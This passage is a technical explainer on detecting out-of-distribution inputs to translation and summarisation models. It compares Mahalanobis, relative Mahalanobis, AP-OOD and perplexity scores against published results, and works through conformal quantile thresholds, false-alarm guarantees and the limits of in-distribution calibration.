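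They then compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these averages over the reference data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A difference of a given size counts more toward the distance when the feature varies little in the reference data. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, a larger distance always means a lower probability density.

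That assumption of a single cluster is the main weakness. Suppose a Spanish translator's reference data contain short greetings and long business letters that form separate clusters. The mean lies between them, where there may be no Spanish sentences, and a Catalan sentence that lands there has a distance near zero. For a classifier, the usual solution is to fit one cluster per label, but a generator has no such labels. Darrin and colleagues plotted the encoder vectors of translators and found several clusters.

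The distance also rises for ID inputs that are merely unusual. Ren and colleagues reduce this problem with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad background corpus. Writing MD₀ for that second distance:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

This example uses two uncorrelated features, each with a mean of zero in both corpora. One reflects something like sentence length and has a variance of 1 in both. The other reflects the language and has a variance of 1 in the Spanish reference data and 9 in the multilingual background. Three invented texts have the following distances.

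| Text | Length feature | Language feature | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Spanish sentence | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Catalan sentence | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Extremely long text | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The Mahalanobis distance can't separate the first two texts, but the relative version can, because the effect of length cancels. However, the third row shows that with the relative version, a text equally far from both corpora can look normal however extreme it is. The background should vary in the ways the team cares about. A background of varied Spanish would not help much with detecting Catalan in this example, because the language feature would vary no more in it than in the reference data.

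For the output version, Ren and colleagues fit the ID mean and covariance to human-written summaries and translations, but a live system scores text that the model generates. The calibration sample must therefore consist of outputs that the model generates for ID inputs. Human-written versions would probably score lower, giving a threshold that rejects too much.

### Why perplexity failed on news from another publisher

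Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. They tested it on news from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual chats. They used C4, a large collection of English web pages, as the background, and fitted the two distances using 10,000 examples each from XSUM and C4. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Chats (SAMSum) |
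|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Every score works fairly well on Reddit and chats, which differ greatly from BBC news. Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail are a harder test. Perplexity does worse than chance on them because the model is usually more confident on these articles than on BBC ones, but the output version of the relative distance still reaches 0.958. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from human-written ones.

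The translation experiment used an English-to-French model trained on WMT15, a standard collection of translated text that includes news, with web text as the background. The input version of the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.959 on text about information technology, 0.957 on the Koran and 0.840 on medical text, compared with 0.828, 0.737 and 0.704 for the ordinary distance. None of the scores detected legal text. The AUROC of perplexity again fell below 0.5 on several subjects, including information technology (0.343) and medical text (0.363).

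These results are strong evidence against using perplexity alone on near-OOD inputs, at least for these models. The evidence for the relative distance is harder to apply to a team with only ID data, because that score also uses a second corpus. Its advantage may depend on how closely that corpus resembles the OOD test text. However, Ren and colleagues tested one alternative corpus for translation, replacing the web translations with sentences from C4, and found very similar performance.

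### What averaging over tokens hides

Both Mahalanobis scores begin by averaging the token vectors. Hofmann and colleagues use a toy case to show how this can fail. Each text has two tokens with two features each. In the ID texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In the OOD texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No OOD token resembles any ID token, but the average is close to (0, 0) for every text in both groups, so no score that starts from the average can separate them.

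Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on how similar each token is to a learned vector w. For token vectors z_1, z_2 and so on:

weight of z_s = exp(β z_s·w) / Σ_r exp(β z_r·w)

The parameter β controls how strongly the weights favour similar tokens. At β = 0, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to the plain average. The toy case uses minus the squared distance between z_s and w as the similarity measure, instead of the product z_s·w, because the distance works better with few features.

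Suppose training places w at (1, 1) and β is 1. In an ID text, the token at (1, 1) is at distance zero from w, and the other token is at a squared distance of 8. The first token gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the pooled vector is almost (1, 1) and its product with w is almost 2. In an OOD text, both tokens are at a squared distance of 4 from w. They get equal weights, so the pooled vector is (0, 0) and the product is 0, which now makes the two groups easy to tell apart.

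The full method uses many vectors w_j. For each one, it pools the tokens of the new text, pools all the tokens of the training texts together, and compares the two results. Write Z for the tokens of the new text and Z_ID for those of all the training texts:

a_AP(x) = Σ_j (w_j·pool(Z, w_j) − w_j·pool(Z_ID, w_j))²

Training chooses vectors w_j to make this distance small for ID texts. Vectors of length zero would make it zero for every text, so the training loss also subtracts Σ_j log ‖w_j‖², which penalises short vectors. If β = 0, all texts have the same length, and there are as many vectors as features, the score has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance. Training does not change the text generator.

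Hofmann and colleagues repeated the XSUM experiment with 100,000 ID texts. They again set each threshold to accept 95% of ID texts and reported the share of OOD texts that were also accepted. The best earlier method in the tests on input vectors was Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to pack the ID texts tightly around one point and measures a text's distance from that point. It accepted an average of 27.84% of OOD texts, compared with 4.67% for AP-OOD. Most of the gain came from CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the share fell from 74.20% to 12.88%.

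The gain in translation was much smaller. Perplexity, the best earlier method, missed 77.08% of OOD texts on average, and AP-OOD on the output vectors reduced this to 70.37%. On the Koran test set, AP-OOD missed 80.5%, while a score based on the entropy of the output, which rises as the model spreads its probability over more tokens, missed 55.0%. Translation inputs are single sentences, so each provides less evidence than a news article, and three of the eight test sets come from the same WMT15 project as the training data.

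Another small test used Pythia-160M, an early open model that is tiny by current standards. It is a decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots. AP-OOD had the best average but still accepted 55.8% of OOD texts, compared with 59.3% for perplexity. Its acceptance rate ranged from 1.5% for Twitter posts to 91.5% for company annual reports. Pythia's training data are very broad, so it is less clear that annual reports are OOD for this model.

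The evidence conflicts on whether input or output vectors work better. Ren and colleagues found output vectors better for summaries and input vectors better for translation. AP-OOD shows the opposite pattern, with averages (lower is better) of 4.67% on inputs and 16.26% on outputs for summaries, and 75.25% and 70.37% for translation. Results for one baseline, the Mahalanobis distance on output vectors, also differ greatly between the papers. Its AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail was 0.944 in the tests of Ren and colleagues, but only 0.627 when Hofmann and colleagues reran it. One possible reason is that Hofmann and colleagues appear to have fitted the distance to generated summaries instead of human-written ones. If so, whether the method works depends on a detail that a team could easily overlook when copying it.

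### The direction of a score is an assumption

Like AP-OOD, some other published scores rise as an input looks more normal. The table gives the direction of each formula as Darrin and colleagues printed it or, in the last row, as Hofmann and colleagues did.

| Score | The printed formula rises with | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Unlikely output | None |
| Energy | Low logits | None |
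| MSP | Confidence | Reverse |
| Rényi divergence from uniform | Confidence | Reverse |
| Rényi divergence from nearest reference | Distance from ID outputs | None |
| Mahalanobis, printed as 1/(1 + MD) | Closeness to the ID mean | Reverse, or use MD |
| AP-OOD | Closeness to the ID texts | Reverse |

Darrin and colleagues describe their divergence from uniform as the model's average uncertainty, although the formula measures the reverse. Their experiments probably used the correct sign, because higher scores on ID sentences went with worse translations (a correlation of −0.27 with BLEU), as expected of a measure of uncertainty. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg*, adapted from the original authors' code, has the same ambiguity. It introduces the method as an estimate of uncertainty and then describes it as the divergence from uniform.

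A team can check whether its code's score rises with uncertainty by computing it for two distributions, one with nearly all the probability on a single token and one that is uniform. The uniform distribution should get the higher score. If it doesn't, the team needs to multiply the score by −1.

Calibration on ID data will not reveal a reversed sign. In the earlier example with mean scores of 0 for Spanish and 3 for Catalan, the correct threshold of 1.64 catches 91% of Catalan sentences. With the sign reversed, the team would set the threshold to reject the lowest 5% of Spanish scores. The false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the detector would catch only about two Catalan sentences in a million.

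Correct code doesn't remove the problem, because strange inputs may not make the model uncertain. The score can also change direction between two versions of the same system. Ren et al. and Hofmann et al. each trained a Transformer of the same standard size on WMT15 English-to-French data and measured perplexity on the same kinds of text.

| OOD text | AUROC of perplexity, Ren and colleagues | AUROC of perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues |
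|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.731 |

A change of sign can't explain the gap, since it would turn 0.343 into 0.657. Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, and they used different optimisers, but neither paper isolates the cause. An operator can therefore infer little from a published AUROC for perplexity about how well perplexity will work on a different translator, even one with the same design and training data.

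A team that is unsure whether OOD inputs score higher or lower can reject scores at both ends. In the Spanish and Catalan example, rejecting everything below −1.96 or above 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%. It catches 85% of the Catalan instead of 91%, and it would catch the same 85% if the Catalan mean were −3. That loss seems acceptable for likelihood and confidence scores, because there is good evidence that their direction can reverse. Rejecting both ends makes less sense for a distance to the nearest reference, because an unusually small distance normally means the input is a near-copy of an ID input.

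### Settings that let out-of-distribution data back in

Most scores have settings, and researchers often choose them by looking at performance on OOD data. Darrin and colleagues say they assume no OOD samples are available, and they set their threshold from ID data, but they chose the temperature and α by comparing AUROCs on their test shifts. They recommend a temperature of 2 and α = 0.5. LM-Polygraph uses both values as defaults, so a team that keeps the defaults is using settings chosen with OOD data.

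These settings can change a score greatly. At a temperature of 2, the softmax takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the earlier example with 50,000 tokens, where the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest evenly, this reduces its probability to about 0.013. The score then depends almost entirely on the tail. Darrin and colleagues found that the best temperature for MSP and energy varied between datasets, and note that nobody can fit a temperature to every possible shift. Their own score was more stable, which is a good reason to prefer it.

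Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much α matters. They tested a reference-based score that uses another measure, the Fisher–Rao distance:

FR(p‖q) = (2/π) arccos Σ_i √(p(i) q(i))

At α = 0.5, the Rényi divergence is −2 log of the same sum that the Fisher–Rao distance uses. Both measures rise as the sum falls, so at the same temperature the two reference-based scores must rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC. On dialogue shifts, however, the Fisher–Rao version scored 0.76 and the Rényi version 0.86, probably because the Rényi version used a different α. The paper reports, from tests with dialogue shifts, that values of α near zero work best for the reference-based score. A team without such tests would have had no particular reason to choose those values.

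The same concern applies to AP-OOD, whose "unsupervised" version uses auxiliary outliers to choose β and the number of vectors. It also applies to less visible choices, such as whether to use input or output vectors and whether to average token scores or take their maximum. Picking the best row of a results table is also tuning on OOD data.

None of this affects the false alarm rate, as long as the team fixes every setting before it computes the threshold on the calibration sample. But tuning makes published detection rates optimistic for shifts unlike those used to tune. A fairer test tunes on one shift and measures detection on another, for example by choosing α with Portuguese and testing on Catalan. A team with no OOD data can choose the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of held-out ID translations, or keep the published settings. If a team tries several settings after launch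 and keeps the one that flags the most interesting inputs, it needs a new threshold, because changing the settings changes the ID scores.

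## Setting the threshold from in-distribution scores

With the score fixed, the team still has to choose the threshold γ. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, list four options for a score that is higher for stranger inputs:

1. Set no threshold, and rank new inputs so that a person can look at the strangest few.
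2. Cut at zero, if the score compares two models and zero means that they fit the input equally well.
3. Use a quantile of the ID scores, such as the value that 95% of them do not exceed.
4. Tune the threshold on OOD examples.

Ranking sentences by score is useful for reviewing logs, but a live translation system has to accept or reject each sentence as it arrives, so it needs a threshold. Most scores have no natural cutoff, and a team with only ID data can't tune one on OOD examples. The main method is therefore to set the threshold at a quantile of the ID scores.

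Serrà and colleagues worked with images, adopted none of the four options and reported AUROCs instead. They suggest taking the quantile from the training set, but one of their results shows the risk. For one of their two models, unseen images scored higher than training images from the same collection in about 62% of pairs. Both groups were in-distribution, so a threshold set from the training scores would probably have rejected too many ordinary images. The problem almost disappeared for the other model, where the figure was 51%.

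### How many ordinary inputs to reject

The quantile method starts from α, the false alarm rate that the team will tolerate. Darrin and colleagues' 80% rule sets α at 20%. They worry that the sample contains outliers, which is a reason to reject some of it, but would justify rejecting 20% only if there were very many outliers. They also don't want the threshold to depend on OOD samples, because nobody can collect every kind that might occur. This is a reason to use ID data, but it doesn't favour any particular α.

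The more common figure is 95%, or an α of 5%, which Hofmann and colleagues describe as the typical choice for evaluation. A shared figure makes papers easier to compare, but 95% has no special merit for a working system. If a translator receives 10,000 legitimate Spanish sentences a day, accepting 80% means rejecting about 2,000 of them, and accepting 95% means rejecting about 500. Darrin and colleagues also report results for accepting 99%, which would mean rejecting only about 100 but letting through much more foreign text.

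An operator can choose α without OOD data by considering what happens to rejected sentences. If the system receives 10,000 in-distribution sentences a day and rejected ones go to human translators who can handle 100 extra, α can be at most 1%. If the system only shows a warning next to the translation, 5% may be tolerable. This method keeps false alarms at a rate the operator can justify, but finding the best trade-off between false alarms and misses would require the miss rate.

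The published rejection rates are not a good test of whether such a budget holds on new text. In the translation tests of Darrin and colleagues, every score removed between 17.6% and 20.0% of ID sentences on average under the 80% rule, and several removed exactly 20.0%. If the threshold had been set on one sample and checked on another, some scores would normally have removed slightly more than 20% and others slightly less, so Darrin and colleagues may have set and checked it on the same sentences.

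### The k-th smallest calibration score

Given α and n calibration inputs, the procedure is:

1. Fix the score and all its settings, then compute it for each calibration input.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Set γ to the k-th smallest score. If k is greater than n, the sample is too small for this α, and the detector has to accept everything.

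With 999 inputs and an α of 5%, k is 950, so 49 of the calibration scores lie above the threshold.

The n + 1 matters in small samples. In the invented table of twenty Spanish sentences, a threshold of 7 accepted 19, or 95%. But 21 × 0.95 is 19.95, which rounds up to k = 20, so the procedure sets γ to 9, the highest Spanish score. If the scores had no ties, using the 19th score instead would reject an average of 2/21 of new Spanish sentences, or 9.5%, almost twice the 5% target.

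The guarantee needs one assumption, which Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, states as exchangeability. The calibration inputs and a new ID input are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Put the new score in order with the n calibration scores, breaking any ties at random. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.
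2. The detector rejects the new input only if its score is above γ. At least k calibration scores are then below it, so its rank is k + 1 or higher.
3. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, which gives:

Pr(reject a new ID input) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The last inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Without ties, the first inequality is an equality, and the average false alarm rate is below α by less than 1/(n + 1).

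The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score. A random score would have the same guarantee, although its detection rate would be no better than its false alarm rate. The exchangeability assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If the calibration sentences come from January and the traffic changes by June, a June sentence is no longer equally likely to take any rank. The same happens if one customer wrote most of the calibration sample but sends little of the traffic. Vovk also shows that the argument works within groups, so separate thresholds for short and long texts each have the guarantee if the inputs in each group are exchangeable.

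### The same rule as a p-value

The detector can also report how unusual a score is among the calibration scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* does this with a conformal p-value. The paper gives outliers low scores, so with the direction reversed the formula is:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ a(x))/(n + 1)

The detector rejects x if p(x) ≤ α. This is the same rule as before, because p(x) ≤ α exactly when at least k calibration scores are lower than a(x), which is when a(x) > γ.

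For example, only one of the twenty Spanish scores is 8 or higher. An input that scores 8 therefore has a p-value of 2/21, or 9.5%, and passes at an α of 5%. A score of 10 is higher than every Spanish score, so an input with that score has a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%, and the detector rejects it.

Logging p-values is more practical than logging raw scores such as a Rényi score of −0.2, because a reader can interpret them without knowing the system. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of ordinary inputs look at least this strange. An operator can also change α later without recalculating a threshold. However, a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the input has a 1% chance of being in-distribution, because that chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are and how they score.

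### One calibration sample can be unlucky

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples a team might have drawn, but the team has only one sample and will use its threshold for every later input. If that sample happens to contain few high-scoring sentences, γ is too low and the detector rejects too much Spanish until someone recalibrates it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* illustrates this by imagining many teams, each with its own sample, where the guarantee holds for the teams as a group but may not hold for each team.

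For continuous scores, the exact distribution of the actual false alarm rate is known. Replace each calibration score with the share of all ID inputs that score above it. These shares behave like n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since γ is the k-th smallest score, its share is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest of those numbers, which gives:

actual false alarm rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k)
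mean m = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1)
standard deviation = √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2))

The next table gives the range that contains the actual rate for the middle 90% of calibration samples.

| Calibration inputs | α = 20% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 14% to 27% | 2.0% to 9.0% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 18.0% to 22.1% | 3.9% to 6.2% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 19.3% to 20.7% | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

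With 99 inputs and a 5% target, the actual rate is above 5% for 44% of samples. The standard deviation of the actual rate, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1/√(nα), so a stricter target needs more inputs for the same relative precision. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation is about 6% of the target when α is 20% and about 31% when α is 1%. Even with 1,600 inputs and a 1% target, about one sample in thirty would give an actual rate above 1.5%.

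These figures assume independent calibration inputs, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. A thousand sentences from twenty documents carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones, because sentences from one document tend to have similar scores. With such data, the actual rate will vary more than the table shows. Sampling one sentence per document avoids this, if there are enough documents.

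An unlucky calibration sample also affects any test that combines many inputs. For example, an operator might use Fisher's method, a standard method for combining p-values, to test whether yesterday's traffic contained any OOD text. Fisher's method assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values share a calibration sample, so if one is too low, the others tend to be too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that with large samples and three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a Fisher test with a 5% target gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The paper provides a correction that operators should use when running such a test.

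### Choosing k for 95% confidence

A team may want to be 95% confident that the threshold it actually uses has a false alarm rate of at most α. It can get this by choosing a higher k. Let q be the unknown score that exactly a share α of ID inputs exceed. The actual rate is above α only if γ is below q, and for that to happen, at most n − k calibration scores can lie above q. The number above q follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The team therefore chooses the smallest k for which:

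Pr(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k) ≤ 0.05

Vovk proves that this condition is sufficient, and for continuous scores also necessary. He notes that it follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which statisticians developed long before machine learning used it. Most statistical software can evaluate the binomial probability in one line. For an α of 5%, the results are:

| Calibration inputs | k for the average guarantee | k for 95% confidence | Average false alarm rate with the higher k |
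|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95 | 98 | 2.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 961 | 3.9% |
| 9,999 | 9,500 | 9,536 | 4.6% |

With 99 inputs, the extra confidence lowers the average false alarm rate to less than half the allowed rate, so the detector misses more OOD text than it needs to. With 9,999 inputs, this drawback is small. A team with plenty of logged Spanish should probably use the higher k, since scoring the additional sentences takes little compute.

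Vovk also gives a simpler recipe that replaces the binomial calculation with a general inequality. The team lowers its target from α to α − √(ln(20)/(2n)) and then uses the ordinary procedure. With 999 inputs and a 5% limit, the lowered target is about 1.1%, while the exact calculation allows 3.9%. The recipe doesn't work for a 5% limit with fewer than 600 inputs. There is little reason to use it, because the exact calculation is easy.

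Very low false alarm rates require large samples. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so an α of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration inputs. The minimum for 95% confidence is higher, because at least one calibration score must lie above q with 95% probability, which requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| α | Minimum inputs, average guarantee | Minimum inputs, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
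| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimums, γ is the highest calibration score, so one badly garbled Spanish sentence or unnoticed Catalan sentence can set the threshold for the whole system. A team that wants an α of 0.1% would do better with at least 10,000 inputs, so that around ten scores lie above γ.

The confidence calculation assumes that the team fixes α before looking at the scores, but someone may instead plot the scores and put the threshold where they see a gap. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* gives a bound that holds for every possible threshold at once, so the team can choose after looking. Suppose a team with 1,000 calibration inputs sets γ to the 25th-highest score, which has an average false alarm rate of about 2.5%. The bound for all thresholds is 3.8% with 90% confidence. If the team had chosen the 25th-highest score in advance, the bound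 would be about 3.1%. DKWM, an older and more general inequality, would give 6.4%, because it adds the same margin at every threshold, which makes it very loose for small error rates.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

The quantile uses only the order of the calibration scores. A team could instead assume that the scores follow a particular type of distribution, fit it to them, and calculate γ from the fitted curve. This may work with less data but fails if the assumption is wrong.

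The simplest version assumes a normal distribution and sets γ to the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations for a target false alarm rate of 5%. If the scores are normal, this is somewhat more precise than the quantile. With 99 inputs, the standard deviation of the actual false alarm rate falls from about 2.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The fitted curve also gives a threshold for an α of 0.1%, where 99 inputs are too few for the quantile.

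But many scores are unlikely to be normally distributed. The negative log-likelihood can't go below zero and has no upper limit, so its distribution may well have a long right tail. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution, which has such a tail, with a mean and standard deviation of 1. For a 5% target, the normal formula gives a threshold of 2.645, and the actual false alarm rate is 7.1%. For a 0.1% target, the threshold is 4.09 and the actual rate is 1.7%, or 17 times the target. Relative to the target, the error is largest at low rates, where it is most tempting to use a fitted curve.

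In *At the Edge of Understanding*, a threshold half a standard deviation above the mean rejected 29.7% of clean text, close to the 30.9% expected for a normal distribution. That threshold is near the middle of the distribution, so the result provides little evidence about whether a normal fit would be accurate in the tail, where a threshold meant to reject 1% would lie.

If the d features follow a multivariate normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With 512 features, the threshold on the squared distance for a 5% false alarm rate is about 566, so a calibration sample seems unnecessary.

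In practice, the team has to estimate the mean and covariance, which makes new inputs look farther away than the formula assumes. Even with perfectly normal features and 10,000 reference sentences, a threshold of 566 would reject more than a fifth of new Spanish sentences. The normality assumption is also doubtful, because Darrin and colleagues found separate clusters in translation models' encoder vectors. The Mahalanobis distance can still be used as a score with a quantile threshold, since a poor normal fit may then reduce detection but doesn't affect the false alarm guarantee.

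Extreme-value methods assume a shape only for the tail. The team chooses a high level u, such as the 95th percentile, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed u. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a higher ξ means a heavier tail. If m of the n scores are above u, the threshold for a false alarm rate α is:

γ = u + (σ/ξ) × ((nα/m)^(−ξ) − 1)

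When ξ is zero, the formula becomes γ = u + σ ln(m/(nα)).

For example, with 1,000 scores, 50 of them above u, and an α of 0.1%, the threshold is 2.7σ above u if ξ is −0.2, 3.9σ if ξ is 0 and 5.9σ if ξ is 0.2. Fifty scores are too few to distinguish reliably between these shapes, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. If the team uses 0 when the true value is 0.2, the actual false alarm rate is about 0.28%, nearly three times the target. This error is much smaller than the normal formula's error on the exponential scores, but the method still assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data. A rare kind of legitimate input, such as a customs form that appears once in 2,000 sentences, can form a separate bump that the fitted tail doesn't include.

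Ordinary inputs are usually plentiful, so collecting more of them is safer than relying on a fitted tail. If data are too scarce, the team can report the fitted threshold as an estimate that lacks the finite-sample guarantee.

### Thresholds that papers leave out

Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, complain that papers on distance-based scores seldom explain how to choose a threshold and seldom report performance at one. They tested whether this omission matters for intent classification, in which a dialogue system assigns a user's request to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as reporting a lost card. Requests whose purpose is not on the list are OOD.

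They compared two ways of choosing the threshold. One reused the ID validation requests from tuning the classifier. The other kept a third of those requests out of tuning and used them only to choose the threshold. The table shows test results on two of their seven datasets, with accuracy measured over both known intents and OOD requests.

| Dataset and score | AUROC, shared data | AUROC, held-out data | Accuracy, shared data | Accuracy, held-out data |
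|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Mahalanobis | 90.6 | 90.4 | 44.3% | 83.7% |
| Banking, cosine similarity | 89.9 | 89.5 | 36.3% | 83.6% |
| Banking, MSP | 86.7 | 87.1 | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Stack Overflow, Mahalanobis | 91.9 | 92.2 | 71.8% | 84.9% |
| Stack Overflow, cosine similarity | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.9% | 84.9% |
| Stack Overflow, MSP | 90.0 | 90.5 | 83.1% | 83.4% |

The distance scores had the best AUROCs in both setups, but with the shared data they were much less accurate than MSP. Reporting only AUROC would have hidden this failure. On another dataset, CLINC, no ordinary validation request had a Mahalanobis distance above 3,000, but many ordinary test requests did. As a result, a threshold that looked generous on the validation data rejected many legitimate requests.

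Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation requests. For cosine similarity, the cause is probably simpler. The score compares each request with its most similar validation request, so a validation request can match itself. This would also explain why cosine similarity had an AUROC of 100 on the shared validation data for all seven datasets. Either way, the results are strong evidence from real text that a separate calibration sample matters, most of all for scores fitted to reference data.

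They also used OOD validation requests to set the threshold, choosing the value that maximised the sum of ID accuracy and the share of OOD requests caught. A team with only ID data can copy the held-out split but not that criterion, so it shouldn't expect to reach the accuracies in the table.

Adaptive Decision Boundary (ADB), another approach from intent classification, avoids a separate threshold. It uses a trained classifier's features to learn a sphere around each known intent from labelled ID examples alone, and treats a request outside every sphere as OOD. This assumes that the requests for each intent form a roughly round cluster and that OOD requests fall outside these clusters. The size of each sphere comes from training instead of from a chosen α, so a team that needs a 1% false alarm rate can't set that rate directly.

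Khosla and Gangadharaiah compared the Mahalanobis distance, using a held-out threshold, with two versions of ADB on seven datasets. It did significantly better than both versions on four datasets and about as well as the better version on the other three. On requests about credit cards, for example, its accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 87.2% and 82.8% for ADB. The comparison favours the Mahalanobis distance, because its threshold was set with OOD validation examples, which ADB did not use.

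ADB is also hard to transfer to a translator, which has no intent labels. A team could cluster its Spanish sentences automatically and learn a sphere for each cluster, but the spheres would then depend on the number of clusters, which the team would also have to choose without OOD data. To get a single score from the spheres, the team can divide an input's distance from each centre by that sphere's radius and take the smallest ratio. Setting the threshold at a quantile of this score on separate calibration data would then give the false alarm guarantee that the spheres lack.

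## What in-distribution data cannot tell you: how much the threshold misses

The quantile rule limits the false alarm rate without assuming anything about OOD inputs, but it puts no limit on the miss rate. No other rule based on ID data alone can do so either:

1. A team uses ID data to choose a score and a threshold γ. Together these fix the set of accepted inputs, A = {x : a(x) ≤ γ}.
2. Unless A is empty, some distribution other than the ID one produces only inputs in A.
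3. The detector accepts every input from that distribution, so its detection rate there is zero.
4. ID data can't rule out that the strange inputs will come from that distribution.
5. Therefore ID data alone can't guarantee any detection rate above zero.

The false alarm rate doesn't appear in the argument, so the conclusion is the same for a target of 1% or 20%.

The second premise holds even without exotic inputs. In the invented table of Spanish and Catalan scores, a threshold of 7 accepts 11 of the 20 Catalan sentences. If a customer sends only sentences like those 11, the detector will miss them all. The fourth premise is the most debatable, since a team usually knows something about which strange inputs are likely. But that knowledge comes from outside the Spanish sample, and the team has to state it as an assumption.

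In a milder failure, OOD inputs have the same distribution of scores as ID inputs, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. A detector with 5% false alarms then catches 5% of the OOD inputs, no better than a random score. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, report a concurrent result that no test can separate a given distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance. For example, the outlier distribution may be almost identical to the ID one, and any detector will then reject both at almost the same rate.

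By this worst-case standard, random rejection is better than a threshold, because it catches 5% of inputs from every distribution, while a threshold catches none from some distributions. That doesn't mean a translator needs a random detector, and it is more useful to ask which shifts a threshold catches.

### The same Spanish scores with different strange inputs

Suppose again that Spanish scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and one of 0.842 gives 20%. If the OOD scores are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then:

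detection rate = 1 − Φ((γ − m)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the detection rates for five kinds of OOD input.

| Mean of OOD scores | Standard deviation | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 91% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 26% | 56% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 4.6% |
| −1 | 1 | 0.4% | 3.3% |

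The calibration scores are the same in every row, so a team with only Spanish data can't tell which row applies. In the last two rows, the detector rejects a smaller share of OOD inputs than of ordinary Spanish. In the fourth row, this happens even though the two means are equal, because the OOD scores are more tightly bunched.

The team also can't tell how much detection would improve if it accepted more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% flags another 15% of legitimate Spanish in every row, but detection rises by 30 percentage points when the OOD mean is 1, by 7 when it is 3 and by 3 when it is −1.

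### One rule, seven kinds of text

Real detection rates vary just as widely. The table gives the share of each OOD test set that Darrin and colleagues removed under their 80% rule.

| OOD text | Rényi, from uniform | Rényi, nearest reference | Mahalanobis | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Spanish model | 93% | 65% | 74% | 45% | 36% |
| Catalan, Spanish model | 82% | 51% | 51% | 38% | 41% |
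| Afrikaans, Dutch model | 75% | 56% | 55% | 10% | 61% |
| Spanish parliamentary | 54% | 89% | 59% | 12% | 20% |
| German parliamentary | 38% | 6% | 14% | 8% | 40% |
| Spanish medical | 20% | 95% | 96% | 86% | 4% |
| German medical | 7% | 62% | 81% | 76% | 9% |

The Rényi divergence from uniform removed 93% of the Portuguese but only 7% of the German medical text, which is less than the 20% of ordinary German it removed. Every score in the table fails like this at least once. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, removed 81% of the German medical text but only 14% of the German parliamentary text.

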